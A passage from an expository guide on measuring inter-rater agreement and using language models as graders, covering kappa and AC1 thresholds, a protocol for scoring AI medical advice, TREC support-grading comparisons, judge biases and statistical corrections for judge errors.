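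Adding justifications, by contrast, makes the estimate of reliability more precise without making the scores more reliable. James recommends reporting a confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data. For the first table, a standard large-sample formula gives 95% intervals of about 0.45 to 0.73 for linear kappa and about 0.54 to 0.82 for quadratic kappa. Both intervals include the pass mark of 0.61, so even after the weights are fixed, 100 justifications are too few to establish whether A and B meet it. Halving the width of the intervals would take about 400 justifications.

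### What "substantial" agreement means

The mark of 0.61 comes from a set of labels that Landis and Koch published in 1977 and that researchers still use widely:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| Up to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary but thought them useful as a guide. The labels don't account for the number of levels or the mix of items. For example, two raters who are each right 85% of the time, and whose errors fall evenly on the other levels, get a kappa of 0.60 ("moderate") with three equally common levels and 0.66 ("substantial") with five.

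The label also depends on the coefficient. *On the usefulness of interrater reliability coefficients* calculated 20 of them on each of four data sets and got very different values from the same data. In the first table, plain kappa is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.65. *PrivDev* (2026), a project that maps types of data in software to a privacy vocabulary, uses AC2, a weighted form of AC1, to decide whether its labels are reliable enough. With quadratic weights, AC2 for A and B is 0.83. One could therefore describe the same scores as showing moderate, substantial or almost perfect agreement.

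Landis and Koch wrote their labels for kappa. Vach and Gerke argue against applying them to AC1, which tends to be higher than kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same advice.

The minimum acceptable agreement should depend on how the scores will be used. A kappa of 0.50 may be enough to rank two models whose average scores are far apart, because random errors tend to average out over many justifications. But 0.68 may be too low for deciding whether one patient's treatment plan needs a second look, and there it is more useful to estimate how many plans the raters would wrongly let through. James also describes a proposal to replace fixed cut-offs with the agreement found when researchers repeat the same exercise with new raters. This takes more work but gives a benchmark for the specific task.

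### A protocol for scoring advice against guidelines

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026, *AI & Society*) includes pass marks of this kind in a plan for monitoring AI advice in regulated fields such as medicine, lending and law. The plan is to record every exchange between an expert and an AI system in the same form, then look for patterns of weak advice across thousands of exchanges, much as epidemiologists look for patterns of disease without knowing the mechanism.

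Each record has eight fields. Three hold the expert's request, the model's decision and its justification. Another three hold grades from an LLM judge. The last two show whether the expert contested the decision and what the expert used instead.

The judge grades everything as high, medium or low:

| Grade | Policy alignment (the decision) | Evidential alignment (the justification) | Risk level |
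|---|---|---|---|
| High | Consistent with the policy that applies | The evidence base supports its factual claims | A wrong decision could do serious harm that is hard or impossible to reverse |
| Medium | Partly consistent, with a minor deviation | Partial support; evidence is incomplete, mixed or unclear | Harm would be detectable and could be dealt with |
| Low | Contradicts the policy | The evidence contradicts the claims or doesn't support them | Direct harm is unlikely or easy to correct |

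Scoring policy alignment and evidential alignment separately allows the two scores to differ. In the paper's lending example, a model recommends rejecting a mortgage application because the applicant has a short employment history. The bank's policy allows the rejection, so policy alignment is high. But in research, short employment predicts default only weakly once income stability is taken into account. Evidential alignment is therefore low, and the system refers the case to the expert for review.

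In the evidential anchors, "medium" covers both partly supported claims and unclear evidence, and "low" covers both contradicting evidence and missing evidence. Two graders could therefore agree on a level for different reasons, and no agreement statistic would show this.

Before anyone relies on the scores, the judge has to pass three checks:

1. **Agreement with experts.** Experts grade a sample using the same rubric and reference documents as the judge. Linearly weighted kappa must be at least 0.61, with results reported separately for each field of work. High-risk cases need a higher mark, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval has to reach it.
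2. **Repeatability.** The judge scores the same sample twice under identical settings, and the ICC must be at least 0.75.
3. **Bias.** Tests look for known faults of LLM judges, such as favouring long answers.

If the judge fails, the researchers revise the rubric and try again.

Tempest-Walters argues that with a threshold below 0.61, there would be so many wrong alerts that experts would stop trusting the system, while a much higher threshold would demand closer agreement than experts reach with one another. These reasons support a threshold somewhere in the middle of the scale, but not 0.61 in particular, which is simply where Landis and Koch's "substantial" category begins. Still, the protocol fixes the weights and thresholds in advance, and it requires percent agreement alongside kappa because of the paradox. It also uses the lower end of the confidence interval for high-risk cases,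 which is a sound precaution because that group is likely to be small.

The protocol allows either ICC(2,1) or ICC(3,1). It rejects ordinary correlation because a judge that scored everything one level higher the second time would still get a correlation of 1, but ICC(3,1) would also be 1 in that case. Each new attempt after a failure needs new cases, or the researchers may end up with a rubric that suits only the sample they kept revising it on.

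### The trial on 57 treatment plans

Tempest-Walters tried out the scoring on material from a study by Labinsky and colleagues, who had written descriptions of 20 fictional rheumatology patients and collected treatment plans for each from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists. A rule set beforehand excluded one patient because the guideline for that patient's disease offers no single treatment path to score against. The other 19 patients had three plans each, for a total of 57.

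The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which comes from a different company than the models it graded. It wasn't told who had written each plan. It received the full European guideline for the patient's disease and had to write out its reasoning before each score. It graded policy alignment against the guideline's recommendations, and evidential alignment against the studies and levels of evidence in the same document. Its temperature, which controls random variation in its output, was set to zero. It then scored everything again.

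| Measure | Policy alignment | Evidential alignment | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same grade both times | 84% | 81% | 88% |
| Linearly weighted kappa | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| ICC | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.16 |

Both alignment scores are above the 0.75 mark for repeatability, but 11 of the 57 plans got a different evidential grade the second time, even with the same text and instructions and a temperature of zero. The paper gives no confidence interval. A rough calculation puts the evidential ICC between about 0.64 and 0.86, so the judge might not reach 0.75 in a larger sample.

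Risk level has the highest agreement and by far the lowest kappa. In the first run, the judge rated 52 of the 57 plans as high risk and the other five as medium. Tempest-Walters attributes the low kappa to this skew and expects the risk level to be more useful where cases vary more in severity.

The skew does explain the arithmetic, but the judge also appears to have been inconsistent about which plans were less risky. If the second run also used only "high" and "medium", the published figures are possible only if the judge rated four plans as medium the second time, and just one of those was among the original five. AC1 would have been about 0.87, which would have hidden this inconsistency. The trial had too few medium ratings to show whether the judge would do better on a more varied set of cases. For now, the 88% agreement is evidence only that the judge keeps rating most rheumatology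 decisions as high risk.

The two alignment scores differed on 51% of plans. Tempest-Walters takes this as a sign that they measure different things. Random variation can't easily explain all of the disagreement, because repeating either score changed it on less than 20% of plans.

### Why the trial doesn't establish agreement or validity

The trial carried out the second of the protocol's three main checks. No expert graded any of the 57 plans with the rubric, though the specialists wrote 19 of them, so the results don't show whether experts would give the same grades as the judge. A judge that misread the rubric the same way each time would also have a high ICC.

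The scores for the specialists' plans show why validity is a separate matter. In the averages below, low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3.

| Result | Specialist board | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, average | 2.53 | 2.16 | 2.00 |
| Policy, share high | 68% | 47% | 37% |
| Evidence, average | 1.95 | 2.11 | 1.95 |
| Evidence, share high | 42% | 37% | 37% |

The specialists clearly scored higher on policy. On evidence, their average is below GPT-4's and level with GPT-3.5's. A larger share of their plans scored high, but nine of their 19 plans scored low, compared with five of GPT-4's. GPT-4's lead in the averages comes from only three steps on the scale in total across 19 patients, and 11 evidential grades changed between runs, so another run could remove it.

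A specialist board did no better than GPT-3.5 on the evidential score, which would be surprising if the score measured sound medical reasoning. Tempest-Walters attributes the result to what the judge could see. The specialists wrote tersely and chose some treatments that rest on evidence outside the guideline, while the models more often made claims that the judge could find in it. A true claim counts as unsupported if it has no match in the guideline, so the score measures agreement with the guideline rather than whether the treatment was right.

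That explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. One test would be to give the judge the missing studies and score the plans again. The protocol defines evidential alignment as support from the available evidence base for the whole field, but the trial used only one guideline per disease. The specialists' low scores may therefore be accurate about how well the guideline supports their plans, yet misleading about how well medical evidence does.

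Tempest-Walters calls the trial a minimal application, not a validation study, and names four limits. The trial covers one branch of medicine. Its 19 patients are far fewer than the roughly 500 exchanges per field that the main planned analysis needs. It measures only the judge's consistency with itself. Both scores also depend on the same guideline, so the judge can't account for newer trials or other guidance, and a fault in the guideline can push both scores in the same direction.

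The paper also warns more generally that a plan can follow a policy perfectly and still harm the patient if the policy is bad, so even a perfectly reliable score needs checking against what happens to people. Tempest-Walters proposes first testing the reliability of the scores in real institutions, then seeing whether they flag the outputs that human raters would mark down, and finally comparing them with recorded outcomes. Experts' decisions to overrule the model can't be used to test validity, because the experts will have seen the scores and a low score may itself prompt them to object.

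## Using a language model as the grader

An LLM judge is much faster than expert graders. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of grading models' reasoning on 500 medical questions. Experts took about 3,700 minutes on average, while a judge running on GPT-4o-mini took 52 minutes and cost $0.80. Whether a judge's grades can replace the experts' depends on how the judge is set up, so each project has to test its own.

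### Setting up the judge

The judge needs one claim, the passages cited for it, and the rubric. For the third claim in the trial justification, that means "no extension", P2, and the rubric's anchors. The judge doesn't need the name of the model that wrote the claim, the reviewers' decision, or anyone else's grade.

A better model doesn't make up for missing evidence. The most capable judge that Kumar and colleagues tested scored 0.217 on F1 (a combined measure of errors found and false alarms avoided) without the sources, while a mid-priced judge scored 0.336 with them. But extra text can make a judge less accurate. Placing the right source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points, and giving the judge a plausible but wrong document raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

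When a claim has several citations, the judge can read them together or one at a time. At TREC 2024, systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but the budget covered judging only the first. Thakur and colleagues say GPT-4o seemed to do better with one passage at a time, but they report no figures. However, some claims, like the cycling sentence discussed earlier, need two passages together. For short justifications, it is better to show the judge all the passages cited for a claim, each labelled, and to have it also judge each passage separately if the project needs citation precision.

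The judge should use the same anchors as the human raters, or the two may disagree only because their instructions differ. The TREC prompt also included a warning that fluent text can contain slight inaccuracies, and a suggestion to put "according to the citation" in front of the statement. But it instructed the judge to use its best judgement when unsure, so nobody could tell doubtful grades from confident ones. The "unsure" field in the rubric above marks the doubtful grades.

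The order of the output matters because an LLM writes from start to finish, and reasons that come after the grade can't affect it. The judge should therefore quote the evidence, compare it with the claim, and only then give the grade. A fixed format makes the result easy to check:

| Field | Judge's output for "No extension [P2]" |
|---|---|
| Quotation | The words in P2 about an extension to 26 weeks |
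| Comparison | The claim denies an extension that P2 describes |
| Support | None |
| Contradiction | Yes |
| Unsure | No |

A program can check that the quoted words occur in P2 and rerun any record with a missing or invalid field. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, numbering the source's sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

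Scoring a sample several times shows how stable the grades are. Several different judges can also vote. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026) found that the median of three judges matched human judgement on 33 questions better than any single judge, though the test was very small. Neither repetition nor voting helps with an error that occurs in every run, as happened with the question about adding a second floor.

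The last step is to compare the judge's output with human labels that weren't used to write the prompt. If 300 claims have human labels, 100 can be used to revise the prompt, and the other 200 should stay unread until it is final. Otherwise the prompt may fit the quirks of the sample and look better than it is. Claims about the same trial should go into the same group. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) keeps the two sets separate in a TREC task on judging whether news is trustworthy. Its judge saw labelled examples from the organisers' own baseline systems, so the researchers left those systems out when they validated it.

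The test set should contain every type of error that matters, because overall accuracy can hide a weakness on one type. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), seven judges chose the better of two answers, one of which contained a planted error. On 245 hard items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, 89.7%, against 80.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But when the error was a missing qualification, Sonnet was right only 59.2% of the time, and Haiku did 11.3 points better. A project worried about omissions like the extension would have picked the wrong judge if it had gone by overall accuracy.

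### The TREC 2024 comparison

The study by Thakur and colleagues is the largest direct test of an LLM judge on a three-level support scale. It covers 45 submissions on 36 topics, with 10,907 human labels. On 22 topics, assessors graded 6,742 sentence–passage pairs from scratch. On the other 14, they graded 4,165 pairs after seeing GPT-4o's label. GPT-4o graded every pair and returned only a label.

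In the from-scratch condition, the assessors and GPT-4o gave the same label 56% of the time. The table shows the share of pairs in each combination of labels. The paper's text gives five of these figures, and the other four follow from its label totals.

| | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total for assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessor: none** | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% | 34.7% |
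| **Assessor: partial** | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| **Assessor: full** | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% | 40.8% |
| **Total for GPT-4o** | 18.0% | 35.9% | 46.1% | 100% |

Two unrelated sets of labels with these totals would match on 33.9% of pairs, so kappa is (0.560 − 0.339) / (1 − 0.339) = 0.33. With linear weights it is 0.43, well below the 0.61 required by the Tempest-Walters protocol. GPT-4o was also the more lenient grader, giving the higher label on about 31% of pairs and the lower one on 13%.

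Both GPT-4o and the human assessors made mistakes. GPT-4o sometimes treated similar terms, such as "police" and "security specialists", as the same, or overlooked the end of a sentence and rated it as fully supported. It also rated sentences as partially supported when the passage shared their theme but backed none of their content. Assessors missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. One rated a sentence about Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas both being 19 as unsupported, although the passage gives both ages. Occasionally they rated a sentence as fully supported when the passage didn't contain the information, perhaps relying on memory.

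### Why 72% may be too high

When assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, exact matches rose to 72%. The same calculation gives a kappa of 0.57. The label may have helped assessors notice evidence they would have missed. The rise could also reflect *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a value one has already seen.

The breakdown of disagreements favours anchoring as the explanation. Reconstructing the second table in the same way shows that one-level disagreements fell from about 37% of pairs to 20%, while two-level disagreements stayed at about 7%. If GPT-4o's labels had mainly alerted people to evidence they had overlooked, cases where the assessor chose no support and GPT-4o chose full support should have become less common, but they rose slightly, from 5.9% to 6.3%. People seem to have overruled the label when it looked clearly wrong and accepted it when the choice was close.

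The two conditions used different topics, so this is not proof. A cleaner test would give the same pairs to two groups, show the machine's label to only one, and deliberately make some of those labels wrong. The share of wrong labels that people kept would measure the anchoring directly.

Having people edit a judge model's labels is a reasonable way to produce grades quickly. But agreement with people who have seen the judge's answers can't validate the judge, so people have to label the validation data without seeing those answers.

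### Why rankings agreed better than labels

The study also ranked the 45 submissions by average support, once with the assessors' labels and once with GPT-4o's. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau above 0.79. *Kendall's tau* is the share of pairs of submissions that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.79 means about nine pairs in ten were in the same order.

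A kappa of 0.33 and a tau of 0.79 can come from the same labels. Each submission's score in the from-scratch condition averages about 150 labels, so many individual errors cancel out. A judge that is equally lenient towards every submission also leaves their order unchanged. Ranking is also easier when the submissions differ widely in quality. The high tau is therefore good evidence for using GPT-4o to compare systems that differ widely in quality, but not for using it to decide whether a particular sentence is supported.

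Thakur and colleagues then had another person, who did not see the labels, regrade 537 of the pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o disagreed. In the from-scratch condition, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%, and chose the label neither had given in the other 18%. In the second condition, the person sided with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with the assessor 37%.

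These results don't show how accurate GPT-4o is overall, because the sample left out every pair on which it agreed with the assessor. Assuming the new reader is always right, GPT-4o's accuracy would be about 78% if all the matching labels were correct (the 56% that matched, plus 51% of the other 44%), but about 67% if only four in five were. The sample can at most show the difference in accuracy between GPT-4o and the assessors. GPT-4o would be about 9 points more accurate in either case, since matching labels raise or lower both accuracies equally.

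Even that difference depends on one lenient reader, who labeled half of the disputed pairs as fully supported, while the assessors had labeled 47% of them as unsupported. GPT-4o had the higher label in about 70% of from-scratch disagreements, so a lenient reader would tend to agree with it more often, whether or not its labels were more accurate. Llama 3.1 405B also agreed more with GPT-4o than with the assessors, but that may only show that the two models label in similar ways. Both labeled about half of the disputed pairs as partially supported. A fair check would include a random sample of pairs with matching labels and use several readers for each pair.

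### TREC 2025 and a newer judge

The following year, Upadhyay and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and compared it with human assessors on 17 topics. They again found that the rankings agreed well, and concluded that the judge can reliably replace people for scoring whole submissions.

In the published scores, GPT-OSS was more lenient than the assessors on nearly every submission, usually by between 0.05 and 0.20. Each score is an average over all the sentences in a submission, with full support counted as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. The assessors gave one submission 0.48 and GPT-OSS gave it 0.79, while another went only from 0.54 to 0.60. The assessors therefore preferred the second submission, and GPT-OSS clearly preferred the first. Rank correlation across more than 50 submissions can be high despite reversals like this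 one, which matter to someone choosing between two systems.

The same track tested LLMs at grading document relevance on a five-level scale. The best result also came from GPT-OSS 120B, which matched assessors exactly on 34% of documents, with a kappa of 0.21. Grading relevance is a different task from grading support, but the result again shows that a newer model doesn't guarantee close agreement on single items.

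### The pull towards the middle

GPT-4o chose "partial" for 36% of pairs, while the assessors chose it for 25%. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) found a stronger bias toward middle scores, known as *central tendency*, in a clinical test. Patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven, and a rater scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers compared LLM and human scores on 597 drawings, about 100 for each level.

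GPT-5 came within one point of the human score 92% of the time, slightly ahead of an image model trained specifically on these drawings. But it correctly scored only 35% of the drawings that deserved 0, and gave most of the others a 1. It correctly scored only 22% of those that deserved 5, and gave another 60% a 4. It matched the human score exactly on about 43% of all the drawings, an estimate based on its published error figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet shifted scores towards the middle even more. Errors on the lowest scores matter most, because those scores may indicate cognitive impairment.

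GPT-5 evidently could give a 5, since it gave that score to 26 drawings that deserved a 4. Showing it 30 scored examples, five for each level, raised its accuracy from 22% to 52% on the best drawings but only from 35% to 41% on the worst. Removing the medical language from the prompt made its scores worse overall, which suggests caution about medical topics was not the cause.

Not every judge behaves this way. The one in *Autorubric* avoided the middle levels. You can check a judge's behavior by measuring its accuracy separately for each level that the human raters assigned.

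Testing only whether scores fall "within one point" of each other hides the problem, especially on a short scale. The table below shows how often two kinds of careless judge would pass that test if every level were equally common.

| Levels | Random guess, exact | Random guess, within one | Always the middle, within one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 78% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 52% | 60% |
| 6 | 17% | 44% | 50% |
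| 11 | 9% | 26% | 27% |

Agreement within one level is a weak test on a three-level support scale, because a judge that always answers "partial" would score 100%. GPT-4o was within one level of the TREC assessors on 93% of from-scratch pairs. Unrelated labels with the same totals would have been within one level on 77%.

### Plausible reasons and missing steps

A justification can influence an LLM judge as it can influence a person. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that judge answers to questions about images. The judges always saw the image, and each answer came either alone or with an explanation in its favour.

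| Average over 14 judges | Answer alone | With a plain justification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% |

The judges accepted more answers, both right and wrong, with no clear change in their ability to tell the two apart. The extra right answers they accepted nearly made up for the extra wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points, and anyone tracking only accuracy would have missed the change.

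Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as plain justifications. Text that looked like an explanation but had no content did not have this effect, so the judges were apparently responding to specific reasons for the answer. The effect was largest among the open-source models. Two proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without, although Luna showed the effect on a second set of images.

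Neither asking judges to reason before their verdict nor changing the rating scale removed the effect. Telling them to be conservative raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25% in relative terms, and having them answer the question first raised it by 13%. The results varied widely between judges, with the conservative instruction adding 22.7 points for one and taking 1 point away from another.

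These judges were grading answers. A judge grading support has to see the justification, but it can see one claim at a time, without the surrounding argument. Grading the decision in a separate run that leaves out the reasons is also sensible. Cai and colleagues did not test these measures, but they found that the effect grew when the answer and the explanation formed one continuous text.

A judge may also overlook faulty steps when the conclusion is correct. In a logic puzzle described in *LogicGraph* (2026), a model had to show that a product was "controlled". It cited the facts that the product was operational and a dispenser, but not the rule connecting those facts to the conclusion. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the LLM judges accepted it, apparently filling in the rule themselves. In the trial example, a judge could likewise assume that the review excludes studies shorter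 than 24 weeks when neither the justification nor the passages mention that rule.

*C2-Faith* (2026) altered steps in chains of mathematical reasoning and examined what o4-mini, acting as the judge, wrote about them. When o4-mini wrongly accepted a step, it tended to use phrases such as "directly follows". It was more likely to miss errors in steps full of procedural words like "let" and "substitute", and more likely to catch them in steps with concrete equations. This suggests that o4-mini accepted steps that sounded right unless they contained something definite to check.

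Checking the answer does not replace checking the steps. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that, in the reasoning of models trained to think at length, only 14.4% of faulty steps led to a wrong final answer. Another 79.6% had no connection to the answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought, and 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still correct. Short justifications probably contain fewer abandoned steps, but a false claim such as "no extension" can still accompany a correct exclusion. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) points out that checking a chain of reasoning usually takes more skill than checking the answer, so a judge that can check answers may fail at checking the reasoning.

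One remedy is to split the grading among several judges. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) replaced a single overall judge with five, one for the final answer and four for different kinds of faulty step. Together they reached an F1 of 0.93 against human labels. Justifications can be handled similarly, by grading each claim separately and then checking whether the conclusion follows from the claims that passed.

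### Giving the judge an expert's reasoning

Zhou and colleagues tried another remedy, in which doctors listed the reasoning steps needed for each of the 500 medical questions. The judge then received a model's rationale with one of these steps at a time and marked whether the rationale supported that step, yes or no. The score was the share of steps that the judge marked yes. For comparison, the same judge worked without the list, estimating how many steps the question required and how many of them the rationale covered.

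| | Experts | Judge with expert steps | Judge without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of scores for 12 models | 0.45–0.76 | 0.48–0.77 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Correlation with experts' scores | – | 0.68–0.87 | 0.01–0.27 |
| Kendall's tau with experts' ranking | – | 0.88 | 0.06 |

Without the list, the judge gave every model a high score, and its ranking was almost unrelated to the experts' ranking. This was a much worse failure than GPT-4o's at TREC, where lenient grading left the ranking largely unchanged.

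Some of the improvement may come from splitting up the task rather than from the expert steps, because the better judge answered a series of yes-or-no questions while the other had to count steps in one go. The paper also gives two different accounts of how the experts worked. In one, they counted the steps they thought necessary, and in the other, they looked for the steps already on the list. If they used the list, some of their agreement with the judge comes from sharing it.

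The scores still depended on the judging model. Average scores for one model's rationales were between 0.52 and 0.55 with large judges, but between 0.70 and 0.89 with three small Llama models. Even GPT-4o-mini made mistakes, such as giving credit for an idea that the rationale raised and then rejected.

This method measures how much of the expected reasoning a rationale contains, not whether the source supports it. A rationale that included every expert step and added three invented symptoms would get full marks. Expert steps are useful when there is a known route to the answer and the main worry is that the model will leave part of it out. To grade support, the judge still needs the source.

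### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

A judge with known error rates can still give a usable overall figure. Suppose it reports full support for 60% of a model's claims. On a separate set with human labels, it gave full support to 90% of the claims that really had it (its *sensitivity*) and to 25% of those that didn't, which makes its *specificity* 75%. If θ is the true share with full support, then

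0.60 = 0.90 × θ + 0.25 × (1 − θ)

θ = (0.60 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.54

The corrected share is 54%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this method to LLM judges and adds confidence intervals, which reports usually omit. The formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978. Real error rates can be at least as high as those in the example. GPT-4o rated 75% of the pairs that TREC assessors considered fully supported as fully supported, and gave the same rating to 27% of the others.

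The result depends on several assumptions:

- The human labels are right. If they aren't, 54% is an estimate of what those raters would have reported.
- The judge makes errors at the same rates on the new claims as on the labelled ones. A change of subject, writing style or judge version can break this.
- The labelled claims are typical of supported and unsupported claims. Control items with obvious errors would make the judge look too good.
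- There are only two categories, so partial and no support count together. Three levels need an error rate for every combination of true and reported level.

The correction also magnifies errors. It divides by 0.65, the difference between the judge's two pass rates, so an error of one point in the raw figure becomes 1.5 points in the corrected one. For a weak judge that passed 60% of supported claims and 50% of unsupported ones, the same error would become 10 points.

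*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about using one set of error rates to compare several models. Suppose a second model also has a true rate of 54%, but writes so fluently that the judge passes 40% of its unsupported claims instead of 25%. The judge will report 67% for it, 7 points above the first model's 60%. Correcting both scores with the first model's error rates gives 65% and 54%, which widens the false lead to 11 points. A comparison needs a labelled sample for each model, or at least a check that the judge's error rates are similar for all of them.

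### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

The correction uses human labels only to estimate how often the judge errs. If those labels come from a random sample of the claims under study, they also give a direct estimate of the share of claims that are supported. A newer family of methods, *prediction-powered inference*, uses both kinds of information.

Suppose people and the judge both grade 200 randomly chosen claims, and the judge grades 1,000 more. On the 200, people mark 54% as fully supported and the judge marks 60%, so the judge is 6 points too high. The judge also marks 60% of the 1,000 as fully supported, and subtracting the 6 points gives an estimate of 54%. More refined versions of this correction give the judge's labels less weight when they match people's labels less closely.

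With the error rates from the example above, large-sample formulas give these approximate 95% confidence intervals:

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| The 200 human labels alone | 47% to 61% |
| The judge's 1,000 labels, corrected for its error rates | 45% to 63% |
| Prediction-powered estimate | 47% to 60% |
| The same, with the best weight for the judge | 48% to 59% |

The simple correction does worse here than ignoring the judge. It is more useful when the labelled claims aren't a random sample, for instance because they come from an earlier project or include extra unsupported claims, provided the judge's error rates are the same on the claims being scored.

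With the best method, the 1,000 machine labels add as much precision as about 115 extra human labels would. No number of machine labels from this judge could add more than about 155 human ones would. A judge that agreed more closely with people would add more precision, so improving the prompt may help more than grading another 10,000 claims.

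## Turning ratings into a figure that can be compared

Thousands of grades are hard to compare, so most evaluations average them. The usual weights are 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support, so two partly supported claims count the same as one fully supported claim and one unsupported claim. An ordinal scale can't establish that equivalence, because it only ranks the levels of support.

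### Weighted precision and recall at TREC

Thakur and colleagues use these weights in two averages. *Weighted precision* divides the total weight by the number of citations graded, and *weighted recall* divides it by the number of sentences. Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first has partial support from its citation, the second has full support, and the third cites nothing:

weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

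weighted recall = (0.5 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.50

An uncited sentence lowers recall but not precision, so a system's rank can depend on which figure a reader looks at. One TREC submission, ldilab_gpt_4o, had a precision of 0.698 and a recall of 0.445. Another, based on GPT-4o mini, scored 0.646 on both.

Precision should penalise systems for citing too much, but TREC's assessors grade only the first citation in each sentence, so a system could cite 19 irrelevant passages after a good one without lowering its precision score.

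Even within TREC, "partial" doesn't always count as half. Upadhyay and colleagues also report a score for how many essential facts an answer contains. It uses the same three labels, but a partly covered fact counts as 0.

### How the weight can decide a ranking

In an invented example, 60% of system X's claims have full support, 10% have partial support and 30% have none. For system Y, the shares are 45%, 45% and 10%.

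| Weight for "partial" | X | Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 | X |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.585 | X |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.675 | Y |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | Y |

For every 100 claims, Y has 35 more partly supported claims than X, 15 fewer fully supported ones and 20 fewer unsupported ones. Y therefore scores higher whenever a partly supported claim counts for more than 15/35, or about 0.43, of a fully supported one.

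The average can also be written in terms of two shares that need no weight. With w as the weight for "partial",

average = (1 − w) × share with full support + w × share with at least some support

X leads on the first share, 60% to 45%, and Y leads on the second, 90% to 70%, so which system scores higher depends on the weight. If one system led on both shares, it would score higher at every weight from 0 to 1.

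One group's ratings show *stochastic dominance* over another's if, at every cutoff on the scale, a larger share of that group's ratings falls above it. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, argue that researchers should test for this before comparing averages. In their invented example, students report more sadness than Marines on average, but a larger share of Marines say they are "always" sad. A test based on ranks doesn't solve the problem, because it also reduces each group to a typical value.

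Reports should give the share of claims at each level and the average score at several weights for partly supported claims, including 0 and 1. The main weight should reflect what a partly supported claim is worth to the user, and researchers should choose it before seeing the results. If a person has to correct every claim that lacks full support, 0 may be more realistic than 0.5. Sönning, Krug and colleagues (2024), in *Latent-variable modeling of ordinal outcomes in language data analysis*, also recommend checking whether conclusions hold under reasonable changes to the numbers assigned to the categories. In their survey of linguistics journals, all but one of the 121 analyses that turned ordered categories into numbers used equal steps.

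### A model for ordered scores

Ordinal regression avoids assigning numbers to the levels. Its most common form, the *cumulative-link model*, assumes that each grade reflects a hidden, continuous quantity, here how well the evidence supports a claim. Two thresholds divide this quantity into levels. A claim below the first gets "no support", one between them gets "partial", and one above the second gets "full".

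Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute to analysing grades from people and LLM judges, use a version that can be written as

log odds of a grade at level k or below = ck − (system + rater + item)

The log odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and ck is the threshold above level k. The terms in brackets raise the hidden quantity for a better system, a more lenient rater or an easier item, and lower it in the opposite cases.

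Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 0.5. When the terms add up to 0, the model predicts no support for 27% of claims, partial support for 35% and full support for 38%. If the system is better by 1, the shares become 12%, 26% and 62%. If a rater who is stricter by 1 then grades that better system, the shares return to their original values. Average ratings would make the two systems look equal. The model can separate the rater's strictness from the system's quality, provided that raters have graded claims from more than one system.

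Dubois and colleagues also add a term for each combination of grader and system, which can show whether an LLM judge favours answers from its own model family. The units of the hidden scale are arbitrary, so results are easier to read when converted into the predicted share of ratings at each level.

On scales with more levels, you can compare the gaps between thresholds to see whether the steps are equal. A three-level scale has only two thresholds, and therefore one gap and nothing to compare it to, so you can't use the model to determine what "partial" should be worth.

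### Do averages mislead?

*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) shows that treating ordered ratings as measurements can produce a difference where none exists, hide a real one, or reverse the order of two groups. These errors can occur even when several ratings are averaged. Liddell and Kruschke looked at articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, which usually ask how far people agree with a statement. Every article that analysed ordinal data had treated the ratings as measurements.

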